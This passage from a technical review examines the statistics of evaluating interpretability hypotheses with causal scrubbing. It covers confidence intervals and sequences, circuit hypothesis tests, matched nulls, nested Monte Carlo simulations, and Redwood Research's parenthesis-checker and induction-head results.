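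Hoeffding's interval has no such weakness because it depends only on the number of runs and the range of the score. For a score between 0 and 1 and an error probability of $\delta$, its half-width is $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2N)}$. A half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 runs, compared with 73 for the normal interval if the accuracy is 0.95. But 73 runs would contain only three or four failures, too few for the normal approximation, so the exact binomial interval is safer.

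When outputs share pools, each complete rebuild counts as one observation because of the variance floor. With 20 rebuilds, the confidence interval is the overall mean plus or minus 2.09 standard errors.

For ratios such as percentage of loss recovered, the delta method approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimate. Fieller's method keeps every ratio $r$ for which the numerator minus $r$ times the denominator is not significantly different from zero. Suppose the shuffled loss has a standard error of 0.1 and the other two losses are exact. For the strong behaviour, with losses of 0.20, 0.70 and 2.20, the delta method gives 72.5% to 77.5% and Fieller's method gives 72.3% to 77.2%. For the weak behaviour, with losses of 2.00, 2.05 and 2.20, the delta method gives 50% to 100%, whereas Fieller's method gives about −1,150% to 87%. Fieller's much wider interval better reflects the uncertainty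 in the weak case, because the data barely show that shuffling the labels has any effect.

To avoid dividing by a weak effect, Li and colleagues discard bootstrap resamples in which that effect is below 0.01. They point out that the resulting intervals are conditional on the effect not being weak.

### Checking the score while it runs

All of these intervals assume that the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance. Researchers often check the score as runs accumulate and stop when it seems decisive. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time at any single check, but each further check is another chance to miss. For a normally distributed score, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. Someone who kept checking indefinitely would eventually see an interval that excludes the true value.

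Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a solution from sequential statistics to interpretability. The estimand is an average over a stated distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and a stated distribution of interventions $\Pi$:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal D\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,], \qquad 0\le Y\le 1$$

Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain $\theta$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. Researchers can then check the interval as often as they like and stop for any reason. The simpler of two constructions uses Hoeffding's interval at every step but divides the permitted error $\delta$ among the steps, with $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ for step $n$. This makes the intervals wider. After 2,000 observations the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a Hoeffding interval computed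 once.

The other construction imagines a gambler who bets against each candidate value $m$ of the mean. The gambler's capital after $n$ observations is

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)\big)$$

where past observations determine the stake $\lambda_t$. If $m$ is the true mean, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The interval consists of the values of $m$ against which the gambler has not yet made that much. Capital grows quickly when the scores vary little, so these intervals are much narrower for scores with a small variance.

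Asiaee tested betting and Hoeffding confidence intervals on circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, using the task of completing sentences with the right name. Each circuit's score was the share of the original behaviour recovered by restoring its activations. All the circuits scored between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 samples, the betting intervals had a half-width of about 0.005, compared with 0.070 for the Hoeffding intervals. Showing that the 13-head circuit scored at least 0.90 took 102 samples with betting and 1,875 with Hoeffding.

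Another experiment compared simplified versions of a small digit classifier with the original while swapping internal values between images. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version with half the hidden units agreed with the original 99% of the time, and the betting method needed 64 samples to show agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%. The choice of $\Pi$ therefore mattered far more than the choice of interval.

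To test the guarantee, Asiaee simulated researchers who checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 repetitions, and the Hoeffding intervals contained it in 100%.

The framework also lets researchers sample interventions that seem likely to fail more often. The program draws from a mixture $q=(1-\alpha)\Pi+\alpha\tilde q$, where $\tilde q$ favours suspected failures, and weights each score by $\Pi(I)/q(I)$. The weights keep the estimate unbiased for $\theta$ and never exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. In five matched trials, this did not reduce the median number of samples needed. Showing that a poor simplification scored below 0.70 took 88 samples with plain random sampling and 118 with sampling guided by past failures. Showing that a good one scored above 0.90 took 1,217 samples with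 plain random sampling and 3,800 with guided sampling.

Asiaee lists causal scrubbing among the methods that fit the framework but doesn't test it. The definition above draws the input and the intervention independently, whereas the replacements in a scrubbing run depend on the reference input. Scrubbing still fits the definition if we treat the program's random seed as the intervention, because the seed is independent of the reference input and the two together determine the loss. The guarantee then applies to independent full-depth runs, however deep the recursion, but it covers only $S(D)$ because all the runs draw from the same dataset.

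Log loss must be clipped to satisfy the bounds. Asiaee considers clipping acceptable in many cases because extreme values can come from unnatural activations. In causal scrubbing, however, an extreme loss may be the best evidence against a hypothesis, so we would report how many runs reached the clipping limit.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

An interval gives a range for the score but no standard for what counts as a good one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose five tests of whether a circuit deserves the name. Three are strict:

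- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. With the tolerance they chose, the circuit should win on 40% to 60% of inputs.
- Independence: with the circuit knocked out, the model's performance should be statistically independent of its original performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a random connection that the researcher has just added to the circuit.

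The other two tests compare the circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, the circuit should match the model more closely than at least 90% of random circuits. In the partial necessity test, knocking out the circuit should do more damage than knocking out a random one, for at least 90% of random circuits. Each test uses 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, so by our calculation the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to pass.

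Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. The two that programmers had hand-built into a network passed all three strict tests. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Of these, a circuit for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for completing names and comparing years passed none, although both were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. About half of the year circuit's connections could be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

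A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data fail to show a difference, which is more likely with fewer inputs. Shi and colleagues say that they did not study how often the tests miss real differences. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) warns that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not establish equivalence. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* uses the same kind of rule as the pilot test for truncation. It accepts two effects as equal only if the 90% interval for their difference lies within 0.10 percentage points of zero.

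None of the five tests covers recursive replacement. Shi and colleagues take the values for all connections outside the circuit from a single altered input and don't use equivalence classes. The sufficiency test would be the easiest to adapt, since it requires only a score for the hypothesis and scores for suitable random alternatives.

### Matched nulls

Choosing those alternatives is difficult. Several 2026 papers use matched nulls, which are random alternatives that share properties such as size with the real explanation but lack the content being tested.

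The MambaVision paper mean-ablates single blocks of image classifiers. As a null, it applies a change of exactly the same size with the channels shuffled. Over 50,000 images, the difference in damage between real and shuffled ablations, averaged over the blocks of the smallest MambaVision model, lay between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, real ablations did up to 4.2 percentage points more damage than shuffled ones, so the test can detect content. The paper averages over ten shuffles per block, and allowing for their randomness widened the overall interval by 4%.

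*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) shows how a poorly matched random baseline can reverse a conclusion. It measures how often pairs of defensible analyses lead to different claims about where a behaviour is located. When circuits of all sizes were pooled, the discovered circuits disagreed more often than random ones (73% versus 68%). Among circuits of equal size, they disagreed less often (27% versus 42%). The pooled comparison was unfair because a random circuit with more than 1,000 connections touches every component, so large random circuits all support the same claim.

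Other nulls repeat the analysis on scrambled data. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) refits a direction in activation space after shuffling the labels, to see whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect. It also tries random directions with the same covariance as real activations, to see whether any typical direction would produce the same effect. Li and colleagues repeat their entire search for attention heads 99 times, randomly swapping the labels within pairs of prompts each time. None of the 99 searches matched the real result, so the $p$-value was $(1+0)/(99+1) = 0.01$, the smallest possible with 99 trials. Each null search selected heads by the same procedure as the real one, so the comparison also accounts for selection bias.

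These nulls are for ablations and patches of fixed components, and none of the papers applies them to recursive replacement. For causal scrubbing, we suggest listing each input's values at all the interpretation nodes, then randomly shuffling these lists among the inputs while keeping each list whole. This preserves the size of every equivalence class and the frequency of every combination of values, so the share of null swaps at each node stays the same, but the values no longer describe the inputs they are assigned to.

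In the example with 25% null swaps, suppose a replacement from an unrelated input raises the loss to 2.00. A meaningless hypothesis would score 10% without null swaps. With 25% null swaps, its loss is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 2.00 = 1.55 and its score is 32.5%. The real hypothesis's 77.5% should therefore be compared with 32.5% rather than zero.

Beating this null shows only that the values carry some relevant information. To examine a single node, the program can shuffle that node's values among inputs that have the same values at every other node. The real and shuffled hypotheses should also get the same number of runs, so that Monte Carlo error affects them equally. The error then makes the test less sensitive but doesn't produce extra false positives. If the researcher found the hypothesis by searching the same dataset, they have to repeat the search for every shuffle, as Li and colleagues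 did.

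## Simulations in which the true value is known

Nobody knows the true scrubbed expectation of a large trained network, so researchers can use repeated runs on it to measure an estimator's variance but not its bias. They can measure both in a simulation where the true value is known. They repeat the whole estimation procedure many times, then estimate the bias from the average error and the variance from the spread of the results. With twenty repetitions, they can detect a bias only if it is at least about half the standard deviation of the results.

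Most of the simulations below come from statistics and finance and involve no neural network. Any calculation that checks or extends a published result is our own.

### A fixed number of inner samples

Rainforth and colleagues began with a nested expectation that has an exact solution. The outer variable $y$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the inner variable $z$ is standard normal, and the estimand is

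$$I = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\log \mathbb{E}_z[\phi(y,z)]\big], \qquad \phi(y,z) = \sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-2(y-z)^2}$$

The inner average is a normal density in $y$, which gives $I = \tfrac12\log\tfrac{2}{5\pi} - \tfrac{2}{15}$, or about −1.164. Over 1,000 repetitions of each design, the mean squared error fell at the predicted rates when the number of inner samples $M$ grew with the number of outer samples. When $M$ stayed constant, the estimates converged to a wrong value, but at the faster rate of an ordinary average, so this design would have looked best to someone who saw only the scatter.

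The plug-in formula gives a bias of about $-0.44/M$. With 100 inner samples, the estimate would be 0.0044 too low on average. This bias would exceed the standard error with more than about 1,200 outer samples.

A harder problem has two levels of nesting and a true value of −3/32. The error again fell at the predicted rates when all three sample sizes grew, and the estimates settled on a wrong value when the innermost size stayed at five. Rainforth and colleagues also searched for the best way to divide a million samples, both for this problem and for a version with the outer variable divided by ten. Converting their results to sample sizes gives:

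| Problem | Outer samples | Middle samples for each | Innermost samples for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for very large budgets | 1,000 | 32 | 32 |
| Original problem | 1,500 | 10 | 64 |
| Outer variable divided by ten | 190 | 47 | 111 |

Dividing the outer variable by ten makes the outer samples much more alike, so the estimate needs fewer of them. The same would apply to a network test that averages predictions before computing a loss. The best split between outer and inner samples depends on how much the reference inputs differ, and a researcher would have to measure this in a pilot study.

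### READ and nested Monte Carlo

Syed and Wang tested READ, their unbiased estimator with random numbers of inner samples, on another problem with two nestings. The variable $y_0$ is normal with mean $\pi/2$, $y_1$ is normal around $y_0$, and $y_2$ is normal around $y_1$, all with variance 1. The estimand is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sin\big(y_0 + \mathbb{E}[\,\sin(y_1 - \mathbb{E}[y_2\mid y_1])\mid y_0]\big)\Big]$$

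The innermost average equals $y_1$, so the inner sine is zero. That leaves the average of $\sin(y_0)$, which is $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.6065.

On a plot of log mean squared error against log sample cost, with 20 repetitions per method, READ's slope was −0.97. Nested Monte Carlo had a slope of −0.35 with equal sample sizes at every level, and −0.47 with the outer size equal to the square of the inner ones. At these slopes, halving the typical error takes about 4 times as many samples with READ, compared with about 50 and 19 times for the two nested designs. Syed and Wang also compared running times:

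| Method | Samples | Seconds | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ, 100,000 calls | 462,500 (expected) | 11.9 | 0.0000032 |
| Nested, 400 at each level | 64 million | 43.8 | 0.00035 |
| Nested, 10,000 outer and 100 at each inner level | 100 million | 72.6 | 0.000068 |

Measured by time multiplied by squared error, READ is about 407 times as efficient as the first nested design and 130 times as efficient as the second.

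However, this experiment is a weak test of bias. Errors in the innermost average are symmetric around zero and the sine function is odd, so most of the plug-in bias cancels. We calculate that the bias of a nested estimate is about $-0.6065/(2N_1N_2)$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the inner sample sizes. With 400 samples at each level, this is −0.000002, while the standard error is 0.022. Nearly all of the nested estimate's error came from having only 400 outer samples.

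Using 160,000 outer samples and 20 at each inner level would take the same 64 million samples and reduce the mean squared error to about 0.0000018. READ came close to that with less than 1% of the samples, so it still has a large advantage. But much of the gap in the table comes from how the nested designs divided their samples.

Syed and Wang repeated the test with a heavier-tailed distribution, a noncentral $t$ with 10 degrees of freedom, and READ again converged fastest. This distribution still has the finite eighth moment that READ's guarantee for two nestings requires, so the test did not show how READ performs when that condition fails.

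Another experiment used S-shaped functions and varied READ's two parameters, which control how often it draws many inner samples, with a million calls for each pair of values. Within the permitted ranges, the standard deviation fell as the outer parameter rose. Outside those ranges, some pairs had a much higher standard deviation than their neighbours, which Syed and Wang take as a sign that the true variance may be infinite. A sample standard deviation is always finite, so a researcher using READ on a network would need to compare several batches to notice this problem.

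### Bermudan options

The holder of a Bermudan option, the kind discussed earlier, can exercise it on any of several dates. Its value on each date is the larger of the immediate payoff and the expected value of waiting. Because the maximum is convex, nested estimates are too high on average, and each further date adds to the bias.

Syed and Wang used 500 processors to price an option on the average of five assets. READ made 5 million calls, and each nested design made 5,000 complete estimates.

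| Nestings | Method | Total samples | Seconds per processor: mean (range) | Price (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | READ | 6.9 × 10⁷ | 22.6 (14.6–87.3) | 2.159 (0.008) |
| 3 | Nested, 80 at each level | 2.05 × 10¹¹ | 169.1 (116.1–215.9) | 2.169 (0.005) |
| 3 | Nested, 900 outer and 30 at each inner level | 1.22 × 10¹¹ | 350.7 (316.3–377.8) | 2.180 (0.014) |
| 4 | READ | 2.36 × 10⁸ | 44.5 (19.8–299.8) | 2.284 (0.065) |
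| 4 | Nested, 25 at each level | 4.88 × 10¹⁰ | 118.2 (66.6–189.1) | 2.357 (0.008) |
| 4 | Nested, 225 outer and 15 at each inner level | 5.69 × 10¹⁰ | 350.7 (316.3–377.8) | 2.393 (0.003) |

The last row repeats the times from the third, probably by mistake.

This option has no exact price, so the comparison can't measure bias directly. Syed and Wang say that READ agreed closely with earlier specialised methods and that the nested designs overestimated the price significantly, but the nested prices exceed READ's by only 1.1 to 1.7 combined standard errors. Comparing the two nested designs with each other gives better evidence of bias. At four nestings their prices differ by 0.036, more than four standard errors, so at least one must be biased. The design with fewer inner samples gives the higher price, as convexity predicts.

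READ also did less well at four nestings, where its standard error was eight times as large as at three for the same number of calls. The maximum has a corner, so READ's variance may be infinite here and that standard error may be too low. READ's running time was also uneven because some calls draw far more samples than others. The slowest READ processor took 300 seconds, longer than the slowest one running the design with 25 samples at each level.

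### Reusing inner samples

Feng and Li tested their sample recycling method on an average with the same uniform outer variable and normal inner variable as the first example, but without the logarithm. They kept the number of inner samples at 1,000 and increased the number of outer values. The variance kept falling when they drew fresh inner samples for each outer value, but levelled off when they recycled one set, because an unrepresentative set shifts the results for all the outer values in the same direction.

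The density weights in their method add noise, and the variance jumped when a second outer value began using the first one's samples. Sample pools for causal scrubbing have no such weights, so we calculated the errors for plain reuse on the same problem, where the true value is 0.3144:

| Outer values | Standard error, fresh samples | Standard error, one reused set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0372 | 0.0372 |
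| 10 | 0.0118 | 0.0127 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0062 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0051 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.0050 |

Reusing inner samples reduces accuracy only slightly up to about ten outer values. After that, only a larger set of inner samples helps much, because the size of the shared pool sets a floor on the variance.

In return, recycling avoids most of the inner simulations. Let $\gamma$ be the time to simulate and evaluate one inner sample and $\delta$ the time to compute one weight. With $n$ outer values and $m$ inner samples, the standard method takes $nm\gamma$ and recycling takes $m\gamma + (n-1)m\delta$. In a test with barrier options, which become worthless if the price crosses a set level, $\gamma$ was 32 times $\delta$. A formula gave the exact loss for each outer value. Over 1,000 trials, the standard method took 2,837 seconds with a mean squared error of 0.000032. Recycling samples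 from ten outer values took 85 seconds with an error of 0.000053.

Recycling from only two outer values raised the error to 0.00086, while using five lowered it to 0.000038 for 6% more time. With too few sources, many targets are far from the nearest source and the weights become very uneven. In a second test, with options on average prices, recycling reduced the time from 5,724 to 379 seconds at about the same error. Looking up an item in a sample pool should take even less time than computing a weight. But these tests reuse samples at only one level and have no paths that separate and meet again, so they can't show the bias that such paths cause in pools.

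### Causal scrubbing on synthetic graphs

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) tests causal scrubbing on small, handwritten computational graphs. Because it was known what each graph computed, the tests could check whether better hypotheses received better scores. Each test used 10,000 resamples.

One graph adds four random digits in the order $((x_0+x_1)+x_2)+x_3$. Each of the 24 hypotheses tested put the digits in a different order. The correct hypothesis had a mean squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Exchanging $x_0$ and $x_1$ did not change the loss, since the graph adds them first. Other exchanges raised the loss, and it was higher for hypotheses with more incorrect intermediate sums.

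The other tests used mean absolute error:

| What the graph computes | Hypothesis | Intact loss | Shuffled labels | Scrubbed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ | It computes whether $x_0 > x_1$ | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| The first of two bits, when the label is their XOR | Only the second bit matters | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| The sum of a list, plus 2 | The last element doesn't matter | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

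The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The last two hypotheses are false, but scrubbing leaves the loss almost unchanged.

### How cancellation hides a false hypothesis

In the last test, the final element of the list is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct label is the sum without the extra 2. The intact graph is therefore always wrong by 2. Scrubbing replaces the final element with one from a random input:

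| Original element | Replacement | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

All four cases are equally likely, so the mean loss is 2, the same as the intact loss. The loss falls to an average of 1 on inputs ending in +1 and rises to an average of 3 on inputs ending in −1.

More runs can't fix this, because the estimator is unbiased and the scrubbed expectation equals the intact loss. A single run has a variance of 2, so 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.014 and a million give 0.0014, but both estimates centre on 2.

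The failure follows from the earlier result that scrubbing can't reject any hypothesis if the loss is a sum of separate contributions. The graph never underestimates, so its absolute error is always 2 plus the replacement element minus the original one. Each element contributes separately and averages zero, so the average error stays at 2. Squared error doesn't separate this way. Scrubbing would raise its average from 4 to 6, which would show that the hypothesis is false.

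Changing the loss in this way doesn't help with XOR, where every error is 0 or 1. The intact graph is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11. After scrubbing, it is right half the time on every input, so the average loss stays at 0.5. The post counts this as 100% of the loss recovered, but the formula gives zero divided by zero because the graph does no better than chance.

According to the post, cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly. It is impossible when the model has zero loss on every input, because scrubbing can't lower the loss on any input to offset increases on others.

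### Scores for individual inputs

The paper recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs, which would reveal that both hypotheses are false. On every input, the average change is +1 or −1 in the list example and +0.5 or −0.5 in the XOR example. But measuring each input separately takes many runs, because results vary between runs on the same input. In the list example their standard deviation is 1, so estimating one input's change to within 0.25 takes about 61 runs, or 61,000 for 1,000 inputs.

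If the researcher only needs to know whether cancellation is happening, we suggest two independent runs per input. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the changes in loss in the two runs. Because the runs are independent, the mean of $\Delta_1\Delta_2$ over all inputs is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared change, as in the earlier example of a squared average. In the list example, the mean squared change is 1, and two runs on each of 1,000 inputs estimate it with a standard error of 0.055.

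A commenter on the post suggested comparing the outputs of the original and scrubbed graphs directly, for instance with KL divergence. This would detect a change from one wrong answer to an equally wrong one, which comparing losses cannot do. Another commenter objected that such measures penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random interference inside the model, even when the interference does not affect average performance. The first commenter replied that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset may matter on another, so an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete.

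The same objection applies to scores for individual inputs. Suppose interference makes the loss 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the rest, and scrubbing redraws the interference at random. Every input then has an average loss of 1, and the mean squared change is 1, as in the list example, although the hypothesis may be right about everything except the interference. We think average loss is the right measure for a claim about average performance, and a comparison of individual outputs is right for a claim about how the model produces its answers.

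A third proposal in the comments is to look for the most damaging replacements that the hypothesis permits. One version divides the equivalence classes more finely in whatever way raises the loss most. By our calculation, this would catch the false XOR hypothesis, because swapping only inputs whose second bit is 0 raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.75. But it would miss the false hypothesis about the list, where the loss stays at 2 however finely the classes are divided. Another commenter suggested always using the worst member of a class. On the list, this means replacing every final element with +1, which raises the loss to 3. However, searching for the worst replacement may also pick out harmless noise in a correct explanation, and choosing the highest of many estimated losses adds selection bias.

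### The dispute over equivalent hypotheses

According to the post, causal scrubbing can't distinguish hypotheses that give the same output for every input, such as $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ and $x_0 > x_1$. It also can't show which sorting algorithm the network uses if one node represents the whole sorting procedure.

A commenter thought readers might interpret this too broadly. If the hypothesis divides one sorting algorithm into several nodes and the network uses a different algorithm, the scrubbed loss should rise. Another commenter said there was no problem as long as researchers recorded which parts of the network each claim covered. The authors agreed with both and said they were warning about an easy mistake, not a failure of the method.

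The digit experiment supports the commenters. All 24 orders gave the same total, but only two had a loss of zero, because the intermediate sums in the others differed from those in the graph. Adding nodes doesn't always help, though. For digits from 1 to 9, a node that holds $x_0$ and a node that holds $1/x_0$ have the same equivalence classes, so causal scrubbing can't distinguish them even as separate nodes.

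Whether the two comparisons are equivalent also depends on the dataset. As another commenter pointed out, they agree only when both numbers have the same sign. If $x_0 = -1$ and $x_1 = 2$, then $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ is true but $x_0 > x_1$ is false. The test used only positive digits, so it couldn't show the difference.

### What remains untested

All of these simulations are much simpler than a deep transformer. The nested problems have at most four levels, and the synthetic graphs perform only a few steps of arithmetic. The simulations also do not test large sample pools that feed one another, or how quickly the correction variances shrink with truncation depth. That rate determines whether multilevel sampling saves any computation.

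A small hand-built network could fill part of this gap. If its activations took only a few values, a program could work upwards from the inputs and calculate the exact distribution of scrubbed activations at every node. Researchers could then calculate the true scrubbed loss at each truncation depth and check truncated runs, multilevel estimates and sample pools against it.

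## Measurements on trained networks

Experiments on trained networks can measure how much an estimator's scores scatter and how much they change when a researcher alters the test. They can't measure its bias directly because the correct score is unknown, unlike in simulations with known answers. The recursive experiments in this section date from 2022. Most of the later studies replace activations at only one level, which takes much less computation.

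### The parenthesis checker

The parenthesis checker that Redwood Research studied is a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. It labels strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly. According to the hypothesis, the model makes two checks. The count check passes if the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds. The horizon check passes if, from every position to the end of the string, there are at least as many closing parentheses as opening ones.

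The hypothesis has three parts. Claim 1 is that heads 1.0 and 2.0 (layer first, counting from zero) pass the result of the count check to the output, and head 2.1 passes the result of the horizon check. Claim 2 traces heads 1.0 and 2.0 back to head 0.0, which tracks the proportion of opening parentheses. Claim 3 traces head 2.1 back to a separate horizon check at each position. The researchers did 2,000 runs per hypothesis, drawing inputs from 100,000 strings:

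| Hypothesis | Loss ± standard error | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | 88% |
| All three | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 ± 0.12 | 0% | 61% |

By our calculation, the 72% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, including the uncertainty in the shuffled loss. The difference between the first and last hypotheses is about 12 standard errors, so it isn't sampling noise.

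The drop in scores comes from a change in the estimand. Under claim 1 alone, a run feeds four inputs to the network, and everything upstream of each head stays intact. Under all three claims, a run combines up to 51 inputs, and many of the replacements feed into other replacements. Redwood Research expected scores to drop for this reason.

Testing claim 1 alone is the same as truncating the full recursion at the three heads, apart from a small adjustment to the horizon check in the full hypothesis. With that adjustment, claim 1 has a loss of 0.33. Truncation would therefore leave out a correction of about 0.89, or 21 percentage points. For the same number of runs, the standard error rises from 0.03 to 0.07 with the deeper recursion, so the variance of a single run is about five times as high.

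The two sets of deeper replacements seem to do more damage together than separately. The partial losses, 0.53 and 0.68, both include the loss of 0.30 from claim 1. If claims 2 and 3 each added a fixed amount to that loss, the combined loss would be 0.91. The measured combined loss is 1.22, which is higher by 0.31, or about three standard errors. It is close to the sum of the two partial losses, but that sum counts the damage from claim 1 twice.

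Claim 3 shows how a small error can grow when a test replaces many activations at once. Its first version, without the adjustment, recovered only 77% of the loss. Nearly all of the overall loss of 0.97 came from balanced strings, which make up 26% of the dataset and had an average loss of 3.61. Head 2.1 signals "unbalanced" if it detects a failure at any position, and a run draws a separate input for each of up to 40 positions. If 2% of these replacements carry a false sign of failure, the chance that at least one of 40 does is 55%.

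In a control experiment for claim 2, the researchers replaced head 0.0's output on the relevant paths with its output on a random input, as if it carried no useful information. This still recovered 84% of the loss, compared with 88% when they preserved the information named in the claim. Only the four-point difference is therefore evidence for head 0.0's role.

### Induction heads

The second test used a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each. Induction heads help such a model continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appears early in a passage and "Durs" appears later, they raise the probability that "ley" comes next. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examines two of these heads on web text that ends in tokens where copying is often useful.

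The intact model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two heads ran on unrelated text. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 gap, so they are not on the same scale as the parenthesis scores, which use shuffled labels as the zero point.

An attention head uses a query and keys to decide which earlier tokens to read, and values to decide what to copy from them. The first hypothesis was that queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and keys only on a layer-0 head that reads the previous token. The researchers tested each part separately and then all three together:

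| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average attention of all layer-0 heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves several layer-0 heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies how layer-0 heads affect queries and keys | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

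The last row shows the final hypothesis, which scores lower than the one before because it makes more specific claims and so permits more replacements. The post's introduction gives its score as 89%, but the detailed results and Redwood Research's summary both give 86%.

In the later versions, the combined loss is roughly the sum of the losses from the three parts. In the last row, the separate losses are 3, 9 and 3 points, which would add up to a combined score of 85%. In the first version they are 49, 21 and 10 points, which would give 20%, but the measured score is 35%. Some of the losses overlap, probably because a wrong query and a wrong key can both make the head read the wrong token.

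The post gives no sample size or standard error with these scores, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. The five points between the last two rows correspond to a change in loss of only 0.0027. If the difference in loss between the two hypotheses had a standard deviation of 0.1 across texts, the researchers would need about 5,700 texts for the change to be two standard errors from zero.

The experiments paired each text with one other text and used the same pair throughout, which reduced the variance of these comparisons. An unusual partner then affects the results for every hypothesis, so part of its effect cancels in the differences. Pairing also limits each run to two inputs, however many paths the hypothesis contains. The interpretation nodes hold exact values, so there are no equivalence classes to draw from. The experiments are therefore much closer to path patching than to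 the 51-input parenthesis test.

### Is 72% a good score?

A model that ignored the parentheses and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573. One of the researchers pointed this out in a comment on the results and said the original write-up should have included the comparison. By our calculation, this constant guess would recover 87% of the loss, more than the 72% recovered by the full hypothesis.

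The scrubbed network still has useful information about the strings. It classifies 82% of them correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. Its loss is high because it is often confident and wrong. The researcher expected that rescaling its predictions to suit the dataset would make it much better than a constant guess. Rescaling would be a reasonable way to measure how much information survives scrubbing, but it would estimate a different quantity, since the rescaled network is no longer the one under study. Another commenter replied that, without a much fuller justification, readers had little reason to care about a score below a constant guess.

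The co-author who later said he couldn't interpret the scores gave examples "like 20% and 50%" for the induction and parenthesis explanations, but the published scores were 35% for the first induction hypothesis and 72% for the full parenthesis hypothesis. The comment about constant guessing gives the final parenthesis score as both 80% and 72%, and only 72% is consistent with the loss of 1.22.

His doubts don't depend on the exact figures. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, he wrote that a result like 95% would have inclined him to accept an explanation as basically correct. With lower scores, he couldn't tell whether an explanation was good enough for practical use or too incomplete to be useful. In a later review, he still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available. He also wrote that the negative results had led the team to give up interpretability research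 within months.

We think the scores are most useful for comparing hypotheses on the same network, dataset and scale. The researchers in the parenthesis study came to a similar view, and noted that some wrong features are hard to detect even this way. Their first version of claim 1 left out the check for an opening parenthesis at the start. It recovered 88%, and the omission wasn't obvious from that score until the corrected version recovered 93%.

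### How splitting noise improves a score

Independent draws can also make a hypothesis look better than it should. The researchers behind causal scrubbing showed this with a model that has one neuron for two features, an arrangement called polysemanticity. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answer is $y = ax_1^2 + bx_2^2$, and the model computes

$$\tilde y = (cx_1+dx_2)^2+e = c^2x_1^2+d^2x_2^2+2cd\,x_1x_2+e$$

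The term $2cd\,x_1x_2$ is interference, an error that arises because the features share a neuron. A sensible hypothesis treats the two squared terms as important and the interference as noise. Scrubbing then replaces the interference with its value on a random input. This changes which inputs have large errors but leaves the average loss the same.

When $a=b=c=d=1$ and $e=0$, the squared terms give exactly the right answer, so the squared error comes entirely from the interference, whose variance is 4. The intact and scrubbed losses are both 4.

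Rewriting the interference as two equal halves, $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2$, leaves the model's function unchanged but allows a hypothesis to permit separate draws for each half. Each half has variance 1, so with independent draws their sum has variance 2, and the scrubbed loss falls from 4 to 2. With $k$ equal pieces drawn independently, the loss falls to $4/k$.

More runs won't correct this, because the estimator is unbiased for the new scrubbed expectation, which is 2. The estimand itself is a biased measure of how well the hypothesis explains the model. This bias can also hide a mistake. If the hypothesis left out a useful mechanism and this raised the loss by 2, the loss would return to 4 and the score would be 100%.

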